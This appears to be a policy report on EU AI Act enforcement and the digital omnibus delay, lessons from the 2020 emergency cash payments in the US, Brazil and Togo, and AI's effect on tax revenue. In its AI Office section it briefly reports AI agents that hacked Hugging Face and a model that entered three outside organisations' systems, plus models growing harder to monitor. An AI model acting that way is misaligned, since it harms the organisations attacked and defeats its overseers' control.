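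The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model companies, thought the questions showed careful preparation. Makers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, got extra questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. The Office has 72 enforcement staff, or at most two or three for each company.

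After the summer's security incidents, the AI Office asked for more information about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that got into the systems of three outside organisations. It had found the documents that both companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. One likely difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing done before an AI system or model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agents were being tested. In November the Commission sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

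Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The criticism is fair, though the attack came in July, before the Office could compel anyone to answer. The Office's whistleblower channel might give it earlier warning next time.

By early December the Office had not publicly used its stronger powers. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to go beyond asking questions and use evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.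 The signatories also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims, for instance on how much computing a company used for training.

Staff shortages and politics may each explain some of the caution. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price", according to Soares. Four months is also too short to judge. The Commission took about two years from opening proceedings against the social network X under its platform law to fining it in December 2025, and it had a larger team for that work.

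On paper, the Office has much stronger powers than AISI because it can require access to a model that a company sells in Europe. An American company pressed by the US government not to comply could still leave the European market, as it could the British one, but it would lose about 440 million consumers.

### The digital omnibus

While the Office prepared to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the digital omnibus on AI. The high-risk rules would start 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or equivalent guidance were ready, but no later than fixed final dates (CMS, *Digital omnibus on AI*). The Parliament preferred fixed dates alone so that companies could plan (SCL, *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes*, 2026), and the final law adopted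 fixed dates.

Member state governments gave final approval to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 29 June 2026 (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, 2026). It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the postponed rules would have applied (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit assessment and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
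| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The law also makes the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both, with some exceptions, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Pooling scarce experts in Brussels is a sensible response to having 27 thinly staffed authorities, but member states tried to narrow the new powers during the negotiations, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act*. The preamble asks the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise,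 but it is not binding. The roughly 40 posts expected in 2027 are for contract staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

### Whether capacity or politics caused the delay

The EU officially attributes the postponement to a lack of capacity. According to the preamble, late standards and late national authorities had made compliance costlier than expected and jeopardized the start of the high-risk rules. The record of missed deadlines supports this explanation, as does the choice of what to postpone, since the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission enforces itself and for which a code of practice existed, started on time.

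Critics see the omnibus as a political retreat. FoxxeLabs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026* calls it a deregulation drive and reports warnings from civil society that it would weaken oversight of AI. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause. Regnier replied that there would be none, but by November the Commission was proposing a delay of up to 16 months. The choice of which rules to delay also fits this view, because the high-risk duties fall on many European manufacturers, banks and employers, while the duties for general-purpose models fall mostly on American companies.

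Several parts of the omnibus have nothing to do with late standards and were meant to lighten the burden on business. It weakens the duty to train staff in using AI, extends concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones, and narrows the definition of a safety component, so that fewer systems count as high-risk. But it also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and widens the AI Office's powers, so deregulation is unlikely to have been its only aim.

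Late standards were probably the main reason for the delay, and money for national regulators would not have solved that problem. Even if every state had named and staffed its authorities on time, companies would have faced inspectors without knowing what the inspectors would accept, and the pressure for a delay would have been almost as strong. If the standards had been ready and a dozen authorities missing, the rules could have started with patchy enforcement, much as the transparency rules did in August 2026. Lobbying and the new concern with competitiveness better explain why the Commission didn't choose a shorter delay or a period of lenient enforcement, and why the postponement came with so many unrelated concessions.

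The delay matters most to people assessed by AI systems, such as job applicants and borrowers, who must wait another 16 months for protection. It matters little for frontier models because, according to Lawfare, it does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The number and quality of the Office's staff are far more important for overseeing those models.

### Hiring at near-industry pay

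To fix that part of the problem, CFG proposes that the Commission and national governments recruit people with recent experience in AI companies, along with generalists who know AI policy, and pay them close to industry salaries. Governments would skip recruitment procedures that take months and put the new staff in units that can make decisions, not only give advice. CFG takes AISI as its model and says the AI Office mostly had to settle for more junior people because of bureaucracy and salary limits. Its reviewers rated the proposal very urgent, moderately feasible politically and hard to carry out.

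The difficulty lies mainly in the EU's Staff Regulations, which fix salaries by grade and seniority for the whole civil service and have no equivalent of AISI's technical allowance. The lead scientific adviser's post was at grade AD13, with a basic salary of about €13,500 to €15,000 a month (RegImpact, *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI*, 2024), or €162,000 to €180,000 a year. That is roughly what AISI pays its best-paid researchers, and it may be worth more after tax because EU staff pay a European tax instead of national income tax. But AD13 is a grade for senior officials. A 28-year-old engineer who is very good at breaking models' safeguards would normally start many grades lower, whereas AISI can put such a person near the top of its scale.

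An allowance like AISI's would require changing the Staff Regulations, which takes a Commission proposal and the agreement of the Parliament and the member states. Governments that think EU officials already earn too much could respond to a proposal by demanding cuts, so the Commission has good reason to leave the regulations alone. It can hire temporary and contract staff more flexibly, but still on official pay scales. It can also get advice from the Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

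Paying 38 safety staff an extra €200,000 each would cost only €7.6 million a year. But new spending has to go through the EU's annual budget and fit under the ceilings of its seven-year financial plan. The current plan ends in 2027, so a lasting pay scheme would compete with farm subsidies, defence and other spending in the negotiations over the next one.

CFG acknowledges other obstacles. Recruits from companies the Office regulates may favour their former employers or hope to return to them, so CFG wants conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods, but these make the jobs less attractive to the experts the Office wants to hire. Security clearances for the most sensitive work can take 6 to 18 months, which would cancel much of the time saved by faster recruitment. National governments can experiment more easily because they set their own pay rules, but 27 governments bidding for the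 same few experts would mostly raise salaries.

Higher pay would probably improve oversight more in Brussels than in London, where the main limit by September was access to models. The AI Office can legally demand access to models, but its safety unit has 38 people, far too few to test all the models it could obtain.

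## Emergency payments in 2020: the United States, Brazil and Togo

A government supporting people who lose their jobs to AI would have to find them, decide how much to pay them and get the money to them, and model testers and data centres are little help with these things. Governments last did them on a huge scale in the spring of 2020, when Covid-19 lockdowns closed much of the economy within weeks. American unemployment rose from 3.5 per cent in January to 14.7 per cent in April, according to Licio's (2023) comparison of the Brazilian and American responses, *Auxílio Emergencial e Stimulus Check como medidas de enfrentamento da pandemia*.

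### The United States: a flat $600 a week

Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance. The federal government sets some minimum requirements but leaves states considerable discretion over how much they pay and for how long, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *CARES Act Measures Strengthening Unemployment Insurance Should Continue While Need Remains*. Someone who loses a job applies to the state, which calculates a weekly benefit from past wages. PBS reported in April 2020 that the benefit came to about half of a typical worker's lost pay.

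The CARES Act, signed on 27 March 2020, temporarily opened unemployment insurance to self-employed and gig workers and gave people more weeks of benefit. It also raised every benefit by $600 a week until the end of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. The supplement was flat because many states' old mainframes, which relied on technology from the 1950s, could not calculate a different amount for each worker, as Reuters reported in *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020). Forty-seven Republican senators voted to cap benefits at a person's previous earnings, but states said they would need six to eight months to set that up, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2020). Six months from the Act's signing would have been late September, two months after the supplement ended.

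Congress chose $600 because, added to the state benefit, it would replace the average worker's whole wage. If the state pays half of a weekly wage *w*, the total is

0.5*w* + 600,

which equals *w* when *w* is $1,200. A worker who had earned $600 a week would get $900, or 150 per cent of the old wage. Someone who had earned $2,000 would get at most $1,600, or 80 per cent. The states already calculated ordinary benefits from past wages, so they had the data for a fairer formula. They lacked software that they could change quickly, and the trillions of dollars that Congress was spending could not buy it in time.

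Payments were also slow. The Century Foundation found that states were paying 14 per cent of claims by the end of March and 47 per cent by the end of April. Some of the remaining claimants would have been ineligible. States also added 11.3 million recipients in April, and some states, including Connecticut, did so while overhauling their computer systems.

The federal tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), did much better with the one-off "stimulus" payments that Congress ordered, which were $1,200 per adult, reduced for people with higher incomes. The IRS paid people automatically if they had filed a tax return or received certain federal benefits. Licio cites estimates that the money arrived about 19 days after the act for people whose bank details the IRS held, 26 days for those who got paper cheques and 105 days for those who got debit cards. Some people threw the cards away,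 thinking they were a scam.

The US payment system worked worst for the poorest Americans, because about 14 million people were not in the IRS's records and had to apply online. By December 2020 an estimated 8.7 million people who might have qualified had still not applied. Many of them probably received food aid or public health insurance, but the law did not clearly allow the IRS to search those programmes' records.

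Unemployment insurance also lost a great deal to fraud. Based on a sample of payments, *Unemployment Insurance*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimates that fraud between April 2020 and May 2023 totalled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 per cent of all benefits. The Department of Labor thought this estimate was probably too high. States had identified only $5.3 billion of fraudulent overpayments by May 2023, and had recovered $1.2 billion. The $5.3 billion is surely too low, because it includes only the fraud that states caught.

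### Brazil: a registry, an app and new bank accounts

Brazil already had a national registry of poor families, the *Cadastro Único*. It covered more than 25 million families, of whom 13.1 million received a regular cash benefit called Bolsa Família. When Congress created *Auxílio Emergencial* (emergency aid) of R$600 a month, twice that for single mothers, the government checked people on the registry against other federal records and paid those who qualified without asking them to apply.

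Informal workers who had earned too much to be on the registry were harder to find. According to ITS Rio's *Brazil’s “Auxílio Emergencial” & “Caixa Tem” apps* (2020), the registry covered only 37 per cent of the people the aid was meant for. Everyone else had to apply through a phone app, which the government released on 7 April 2020. Applicants entered their identity details, income and family members, and Dataprev, a state data company, checked these against official records. Within three weeks 95 million people had applied.

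The state bank Caixa paid the aid into bank accounts and opened a free digital savings account for anyone who had none. The World Bank's *The Payment System Used by Auxilio Emergencial* (2021) says the new accounts brought more than 100 million people into the banking system in nine months. By 30 August the government had made 257.2 million payments to 67.1 million people, according to its internal auditor, CGU (2020). Licio reports that the poverty rate fell from 25.7 per cent in 2019 to 24.7 per cent in 2020, despite job losses, and rose to 29.4 per cent in 2021, when the government paid less to fewer people.

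TCU's *Balanço da Fiscalização do Auxílio Emergencial* (2022), a review by the federal audit court, estimates that about R$54 billion, or 18 per cent of the 2020 payments, was sent out wrongly. The court compared the number of recipients with the number who should have qualified according to a household survey. It found 7.3 million more recipients than the survey implied, and 6.4 million more mothers receiving the double payment for heads of household. But the survey dated from 2019, so some of the extra recipients may have qualified because their income fell below the limit during the pandemic.

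Brazil's citizenship ministry, which ran the programme, however, concluded that only R$249 million had gone to ineligible people, according to an article in Congresso em Foco that opposes the privatisation of Dataprev. This figure is hard to believe, because by August 2020 auditors had identified 3.7 million ineligible recipients, including more than 700,000 civil servants and soldiers and more than 60,000 dead people. A single payment of R$600 to each of the 3.7 million would total R$2.2 billion.

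The audit court blames income and family details that nobody could verify, late or missing data, and an early decision to check eligibility only once. The government began monthly checks in October, and the first one removed 591,000 people. Eligibility checks also shut out people who qualified, sometimes because they relied on the previous year's income, from before the pandemic. ITS Rio describes lawsuits over refusals based on outdated identity records. People without internet access struggled to apply.

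### Togo: enrolment by mobile phone

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, had no social registry, and its largest social assistance programme reached only 60,000 households. But the country's voter roll, updated in late 2019, listed the home area and occupation of roughly 87 per cent of adults. A small government team used the roll to build a payment system in ten days, according to *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (Debenedetti 2021). Novissi ("solidarity" in Ewe) launched on 8 April 2020.

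Applicants dialled a short code on any mobile phone, without needing the internet, and entered their voter card number, a second code printed on the card, and their surname. The second code was needed because fraudsters could have copied voter numbers from lists still posted on polling station walls. Applicants then agreed to share their data and received a text message. The system checked the voter roll to see whether they lived in an area under lockdown and had an informal occupation, such as hairdresser or street vendor. If so, it sent the money to a mobile money account, which works like a bank account held with a phone company. Women received about $22.50 a month and men about $20.

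The phone companies opened accounts automatically for people who had none. *G2Px in Togo*, by Webster, Boko and Akogbeto, credits the regional central bank's decision to relax its identity checks weeks earlier. On the first day the platform crashed under about four million attempts to register, roughly one for every adult in the country. A week later nearly 450,000 people had received payments. By March 2021 about 820,000 people had received a total of about $24 million.

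### Choosing recipients with satellite and phone data

In November 2020 the government and the charity GiveDirectly extended Novissi to the countryside, where most people worked informally and the occupation test was of little use. They had enough money to pay only 29 per cent of those who registered in the chosen areas, and they wanted to reach the poorest. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022) describes the method Aiken, Bellue and colleagues designed for the government.

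To choose where to make payments, the researchers used a machine-learning model that had estimated the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square of Togo from satellite images. They averaged the estimates within each of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest districts, and selected the 100 poorest. Surveyors then telephoned thousands of subscribers in those cantons and asked about their possessions and households. The researchers matched the answers to each subscriber's phone records and trained a second model to predict daily spending from hundreds of features, such as when people called, where they were and how they used mobile money. Anyone who registered and had predicted spending below $1.25 a day received payments.

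To evaluate the method, the researchers used a survey of 8,915 subscribers. They scored each person's poverty from the survey answers and treated the poorest 29 per cent as the people the programme should have reached. They then calculated which 29 per cent each method would have selected. They repeated the exercise for a hypothetical national programme, using a 2018–19 household survey that measured spending directly.

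| Method | Poorest people missed, rural programme | Poorest people missed, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| A lottery | 70% | 71% |
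| Means test based on a full household registry | Not measured | 37% |

The phone method was the best available for the rural programme, but it missed more than half of the poorest people. A means test would have done much better, but it requires a full, up-to-date registry, which few poor countries have. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the phone method's precision fell by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly as much as it had gained over choosing whole districts.

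The comparison is limited because the survey covered only people with active phones, and the poverty score used as the benchmark explained only about half of the variation in people's spending. The researchers were also evaluating their own method, though they published its failures in detail.

Most of the poorest people fell out before the algorithm could consider them. Only about 40 per cent of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72 per cent of all those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. If these rates also held for the poorest, and the algorithm then recognised 47 per cent of them, the programme reached

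0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47 ≈ 14 per cent

of them. A third of rural women had a phone of their own, against 71 per cent of rural men, so better software alone would not have fixed this.

*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial that compared 27,673 people who received five monthly payments of about $14 with 21,410 whose payments started later. Food security improved by 0.06 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07. These gains are small, as one would expect from small payments, and the researchers could not detect them in phone records.

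### What explains speed and accuracy

National income did not decide how fast these governments paid people. Togo, one of the poorest countries in the world, paid nearly half a million people in a week, when American states were still processing most of their claims. Income had more influence on how much governments paid and how many people they reached. Giving Compass reports that pandemic cash payments reached an average of 4.5 per cent of the population in low-income countries, a sixth of the average in rich ones.

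Existing records best explain how quickly payments arrived. The quickest payments went to people whom the government could already identify: American taxpayers, Brazilian families on the registry and Togolese voters. The records did not have to come from the welfare system, but they had to contain the information on which the payment depended. The IRS needed to know what someone had earned a year or two earlier, and it already had that on file. A state unemployment office had to establish that someone had just lost a job, and many self-employed applicants had no employer who could confirm it. Both systems served the same country in the same month, so national wealth cannot explain the difference in speed.

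Payment systems matter too, but governments can build them faster than they can build records. Chile already had a basic bank account linked to its national identity number and could send aid directly to more than 2 million vulnerable people, according to CGAP's *Social Assistance Payments in Response to COVID-19*. Brazil and Togo had no system as complete, but opened millions of accounts within weeks. *Cash Transfers in Pandemic Times*, a World Bank review, finds that existing delivery systems helped significantly but were not always necessary or sufficient.

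Accurate payment also depended on whether officials could check eligibility against reliable data. In 2022 Brazil used its emergency payment system to send aid to taxi drivers. Licio counts the speed of those payments as a success, but the internal auditor found that 75 per cent of the money had gone to people who did not qualify, such as drivers with expired licences, Itabira Online reported. The three countries' error rates cannot be ranked, because the American figure covers fraud, the Brazilian figure covers all ineligible payments, and the Togolese figure covers poor people whom the programme missed.

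### How a lasting loss of jobs would differ

Lockdowns made it easy to see who had lost income. A government could pay everyone in a closed city who worked in a closed trade. Job losses from AI would probably be scattered across places and occupations, and an employer might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. A benefit that depended on why someone lost their job would lead to many disputes, so governments would do better to pay for lost income whatever the reason.

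This requires recent data on what people earn, which all three countries lacked for much of the population. Some people, such as a translator whose fees halve, would also lose income without losing work, and ordinary unemployment insurance offers them little help. Phone records would not supply the missing income data. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* reports that in four countries phone records predicted lasting wealth better than changeable conditions such as food security, so an accountant dismissed last month would still look well off.

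The size of the payment would also matter more. In 2020 governments wanted people to stay at home, so paying some workers more than their old wage did little harm. If the old jobs were not coming back, the same supplement would discourage people from taking new ones, and it would cost far more over several years. Governments would need to calculate each worker's payment individually, which American states could not do. Errors would also add up, since a fraudulent claim for R$600 a month costs R$3,000 over the five months of Brazil's first phase but R$36,000 over five years.

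Six to eight months of programming was too long in March 2020, but it would be a minor delay if AI displaced workers over several years. The emergency systems of 2020 are therefore a fair test of how governments would handle the first few months of a sudden shock, but they offer little evidence about retraining people or paying them for a decade.

The emergency payments show that support can stop while people still need it. Brazil's government had the administrative capacity to pay tens of millions of people every month, but disagreement over the budget interrupted the aid from January to March 2021, as deaths from Covid-19 were climbing to their peak. A lasting benefit would need secure funding as well as a list of recipients.

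### What the three countries have kept

By 2023, the United States had done the least of the three countries to prepare for another shock. GAO had made 26 recommendations for improving unemployment insurance since 2018, and the Department of Labor had not fully carried out 16 of them. The department had given states about $1.4 billion for work such as preventing fraud and speeding up payments, but Congress then cut hundreds of millions of that money in that year's federal debt limit deal, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023). The cut was far smaller than the $100 billion that GAO thinks fraudsters took.

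Brazil kept more of what it had built. The government had checked emergency aid against 17 databases at first and more than 40 by the end, and since 2022 people have been able to start registering for the *Cadastro Único* on an app. By August 2022 Brazil's regular cash benefit reached 20.2 million families, up from 13.1 million before the pandemic, and the average payment had tripled. The government was slower to close the gaps in its data. According to O Popular, the audit court found that an integrated database of public salaries and pensions could have prevented at least R$4.9 billion of wrong payments in 2020. The constitution had required this database since 2019, but the government had still not built it.

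Togo is replacing its improvised system with a more conventional one, using World Bank money to build a social registry and give residents biometric identity numbers. In December 2025 it launched a national payment of 25,000 CFA francs (about $45) to poor households, still through mobile money. Officials chose the recipients with a household means test (Togo First, *Togo Begins Nationwide Cash Transfer Scheme for 700,000 Vulnerable Households*, 2025), the kind of method that had missed the fewest poor people in the evaluation. The announced budget of 3.5 billion francs would pay only 140,000 households, a fifth of the 700,000 in the headline, so without more money Togo will be able to identify far more poor households than it can pay.

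## Tax revenue and borrowing when income shifts from wages to capital

Like Togo, richer governments could run short of money for benefits if AI cut their tax revenue just as more people needed support. Most depend heavily on taxing work, through income tax on wages and social insurance contributions from workers and employers. When software takes over a job, the money that paid the wage becomes profit for the employer or the software company. Governments usually tax profits less than wages, and a company can move its profits abroad more easily than a worker can emigrate.

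### What the shift costs

Suppose a country taxes wages at 40 per cent and capital income, such as profits and dividends, at 20 per cent. Wages make up 60 per cent of GDP and capital income the other 40 per cent, so the government collects

0.40 × 60 + 0.20 × 40 = 32 per cent of GDP.

If automation moves 5 per cent of GDP from wages to capital, and capital is taxed at a rate 20 percentage points lower, the government loses 5 × 0.20 = 1 per cent of GDP and revenue falls from 32 to 31 per cent. The government would collect as much money as before if the economy then grew by 3.2 per cent (32 / 31 − 1), which takes only a year or two of good growth. But this closes the gap only if the amount it spends does not rise. If nurses' pay and pensions rise with the economy, spending remains at 32 per cent of GDP and the gap stays at 1 per cent however fast the country grows.

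The government loses more tax when a foreign company does the work. CFG gives the example of call centres that replace their staff with voice agents from American AI companies. If the whole 5 per cent of GDP goes abroad to companies that pay no tax in the country, the government loses the full 40 per cent, or 2 per cent of GDP. The rest of the economy then has to grow by 6.7 per cent (32 / 30 − 1) to replace the money. In practice employers would keep some of the savings as profit, which the government could tax.

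A shift of 5 per cent of GDP from wages to capital would be large by historical standards. The American labour share stayed mostly between 57 and 64 per cent from the 1950s to 2023, according to *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), an article from the Washington technology think tank ITIF.

### British and American estimates

Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), models a scenario in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) in which wages and salaries fall from 40 per cent of GDP in 2030–31 to 20 per cent in 2075–76, while GDP stays the same as in the main projection. The OBR puts the average effective tax rate at 46 per cent on wages and 27 per cent on profits, so shifting 20 per cent of GDP from wages to profits reduces revenue by 20 × 0.19 = 3.8 per cent of GDP. Tax revenue falls from about 38 per cent of GDP to under 35 per cent.

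To make up that loss in money terms, GDP would have to be about 11 per cent higher after 45 years, which means roughly 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, within a range from less than 0.1 to 0.8. If the central estimate held for 45 years, growth would just about replace the lost revenue, again provided that spending did not rise with GDP.

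The OBR calls the scenario highly stylised and places it at the upper end of those economists have explored. The labour share in Britain has stayed at around 55 per cent of GDP since the mid-1980s, through the spread of computers. The OBR estimates that over ten years AI could replace the work of about 10 per cent of the labour force and assist another 30 per cent. Its main projection assumes that the labour share stays constant.

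ITIF argues against worrying about lost revenue. In its model, the labour share starts at 57 per cent and would have to fall to 52 per cent within a single year, or to 21 per cent by the tenth year, before American tax revenue dropped below its starting level. ITIF considers this close to implausible. The model understates revenue in one respect, because it leaves out the tax that the government would collect on the extra profits.

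But ITIF's test is easy to pass. Revenue in its model grows by about 4 per cent a year, roughly the pace of the American economy including inflation. A government that collected the same number of dollars ten years later would have lost a third of its revenue relative to GDP, while facing higher prices and more pensioners. ITIF's stronger argument is that when past automation displaced workers, they mostly found other jobs and the labour share recovered. Whether AI breaks that pattern matters far more than ITIF's revenue calculation.

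Price and Suresh (2026), in the RAND report *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, consider what would happen to American federal revenue if AI replaced workers. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied 84 per cent of that revenue in 2024, though this somewhat overstates the reliance on wages because individuals also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains. Well-paid office workers contribute a disproportionate share, so replacing them would cost the government more than replacing the same number of cleaners. Price and Suresh find that even if displaced workers got new jobs at similar pay, the temporary loss of revenue would match that of a recession.

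Tax revenue also depends on the price of AI. If a few companies own the best systems and charge high prices, most of the lost wages turn into profits, but the United States would have to roughly double its corporate tax rates to tax those profits as heavily as wages. If competition pushes the price of AI down to its running cost, other firms can undercut existing businesses and there may be little profit to tax. Consumers would gain from lower prices, but falling prices would shrink the government's receipts while its debts stayed the same.

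### Whether growth would ease the budget

Many economists expect AI to improve public finances, because a larger economy makes existing debt easier to carry. The Trump administration assumes annual growth of 3 per cent, while others expect 2 per cent. It projects that this growth, combined with higher tariffs and lower interest rates, will halve the deficit within ten years (the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026)). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, assumes that AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade. It expects federal debt to climb from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056.

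Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, calculated how much that path would change if AI added more to growth than the CBO assumes and Congress did not change its policies.

| Extra productivity growth a year | Who receives the extra income | Federal debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| None (CBO projection) | | 175% of GDP |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 136% |
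| 0.5 points | Workers and capital owners in the richest fifth | 126% |
| 1 point | Capital owners in the richest fifth, while 6 per cent of workers lose their place in work | 126% |
| 1 point | Workers and capital owners in the richest fifth | 81% |

Government debt falls more when the gains from AI go to the rich than when everyone shares them, because richer households pay higher tax rates. This fits with Price and Suresh's warning about office jobs, since tax revenue rises if AI raises well-paid workers' incomes and falls if it replaces them.

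The last two rows show how the gap between taxes on labour and capital affects debt. Dynan and colleagues estimate that high-income households pay an average rate of 25.9 per cent on their income but would pay only about 15 per cent on the extra capital income from AI. To calculate the lower rate, they average 10 per cent for ordinary new investments and 28 per cent for existing assets and exceptional profits, then allow for evasion. The economy grows equally fast in both rows, but debt is 45 points higher with the lower rate.

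Much of the improvement may also fail to materialise. In the case where everyone gains, 30 of the 39 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. Pensions already in payment, for example, rise with prices, not wages. But American governments have kept spending outside the largest benefit programmes roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. If voters want spending on schools and defence to keep pace with the economy, most of the improvement disappears.

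Other American estimates also show revenue gains too small to close the deficit. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3 per cent, to federal revenue by 2030. *Even an AI-sparked economic miracle will not save the federal budget* (Riedl, 2026) estimates that an extra percentage point of productivity growth would add $834 billion a year by 2036. That would cover just over a quarter of the $3.1 trillion deficit the CBO expects that year (*CBO projects soaring federal deficits and record debt, sounding fiscal alarm*, 2026).

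*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) finds that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut annual deficits from about 6 to 2 per cent of GDP. It also finds that effects particular to AI could together offset more than half of that reduction. Better medicine would increase the number of pensioners, displaced workers would claim benefits, interest rates would rise, an arms race would push up defence spending, and income would shift to lightly taxed capital.

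David Miles of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee (*Fiscal risks and sustainability 2026*, 2026) that British productivity would have to grow by about 2.2 per cent a year to hold debt at its present level of just under 100 per cent of GDP. The OBR's main projection is 1.4 per cent, and the 0.8-point difference equals its highest estimate of what AI could add. His colleague Laura Gardiner pointed out that British governments spent most of the proceeds of faster growth in the late twentieth century, and that debt would hardly improve if they did so again.

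The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, expects its members' public debt to rise from about 110 per cent of GDP to roughly 150 per cent in 2036. The News reported that AI could lower the 2036 figure by 10 points if it raises productivity. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Boom Won't Magically Fix the Debt Problem Facing Major Economies* (2026) lists higher employment as a second condition. The estimate therefore excludes the case in which AI displaces many workers and governments have to support them.

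### Which countries are most exposed

A country's exposure depends on how much it relies on taxing work, how much it already owes, and whether AI companies earn profits that it can tax. The figures below use different measures of debt and revenue, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Country | Taxes on work | Public debt | AI profits within reach of its tax system |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Individual income and payroll taxes raise 84 per cent of federal revenue | About 100 per cent of GDP | Home to most of the largest AI and chip companies |
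| Britain | Effective rate of 46 per cent on wages, 27 per cent on profits | Just under 100 per cent | Few, as Google owns its best-known AI company, DeepMind |
| Germany | Personal income tax and social contributions raise about two-thirds of all tax revenue | About 65 per cent | Few |
| Ireland | Corporation tax raises about a quarter of all tax revenue | Under 50 per cent | Large, from American technology companies with Irish subsidiaries |

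The United States can tax the profits of its AI companies but chooses to tax them lightly. Britain has less choice, because raising its tax rate on profits would not reach much of what American AI companies earn. Borrowing is also expensive for Britain. Tax Research UK's *The OBR says we're in a mess* (2025) quotes the OBR's finding that the government faced the third-highest borrowing costs of any advanced economy, with ten-year bonds yielding 4.5 per cent. Germany relies more on taxing work but could borrow more without a crisis, although its constitution restricts how much it may borrow.

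Ireland might gain tax revenue at first if American companies booked their AI profits there. That revenue would depend on a few companies and on US tax rules, so Ireland could lose it through decisions it has no part in.

### Raising taxes on capital

The simplest proposal is to raise taxes that already exist. Dynan and colleagues cite the legal scholar Zachary Liscow, who estimates that the present system reaches about 60 per cent of the economic income of the richest 0.1 per cent of Americans. Liscow would raise the top income tax and corporate tax rates and end a rule that wipes out tax on capital gains when the owner dies. These changes would not require valuing anyone's fortune.

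ITIF objects that higher taxes on capital would discourage companies from investing in AI and research, and would help China. Dynan and colleagues agree that such taxes reduce investment, and add that a country acting alone would raise less money because capital can leave. These objections are stronger for taxes on new investment than for taxes on excess profits, since a company that expects to earn far more than it needs to justify an investment will usually still make it. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund likewise suggested taxes on excess profits and higher taxes on capital income but advised against taxing AI investment (the Irish Examiner's *Balance effects of AI with profits tax and green levy, says IMF*).

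A profits tax raises little from companies that report little profit. A tax framework from Brookings describes a later stage in which AI systems run companies and reinvest most of the surplus in data centres and power plants. Such companies could grow very large and pay almost no tax. This stage remains hypothetical, but companies that invest heavily can already reduce their tax bills in the same way.

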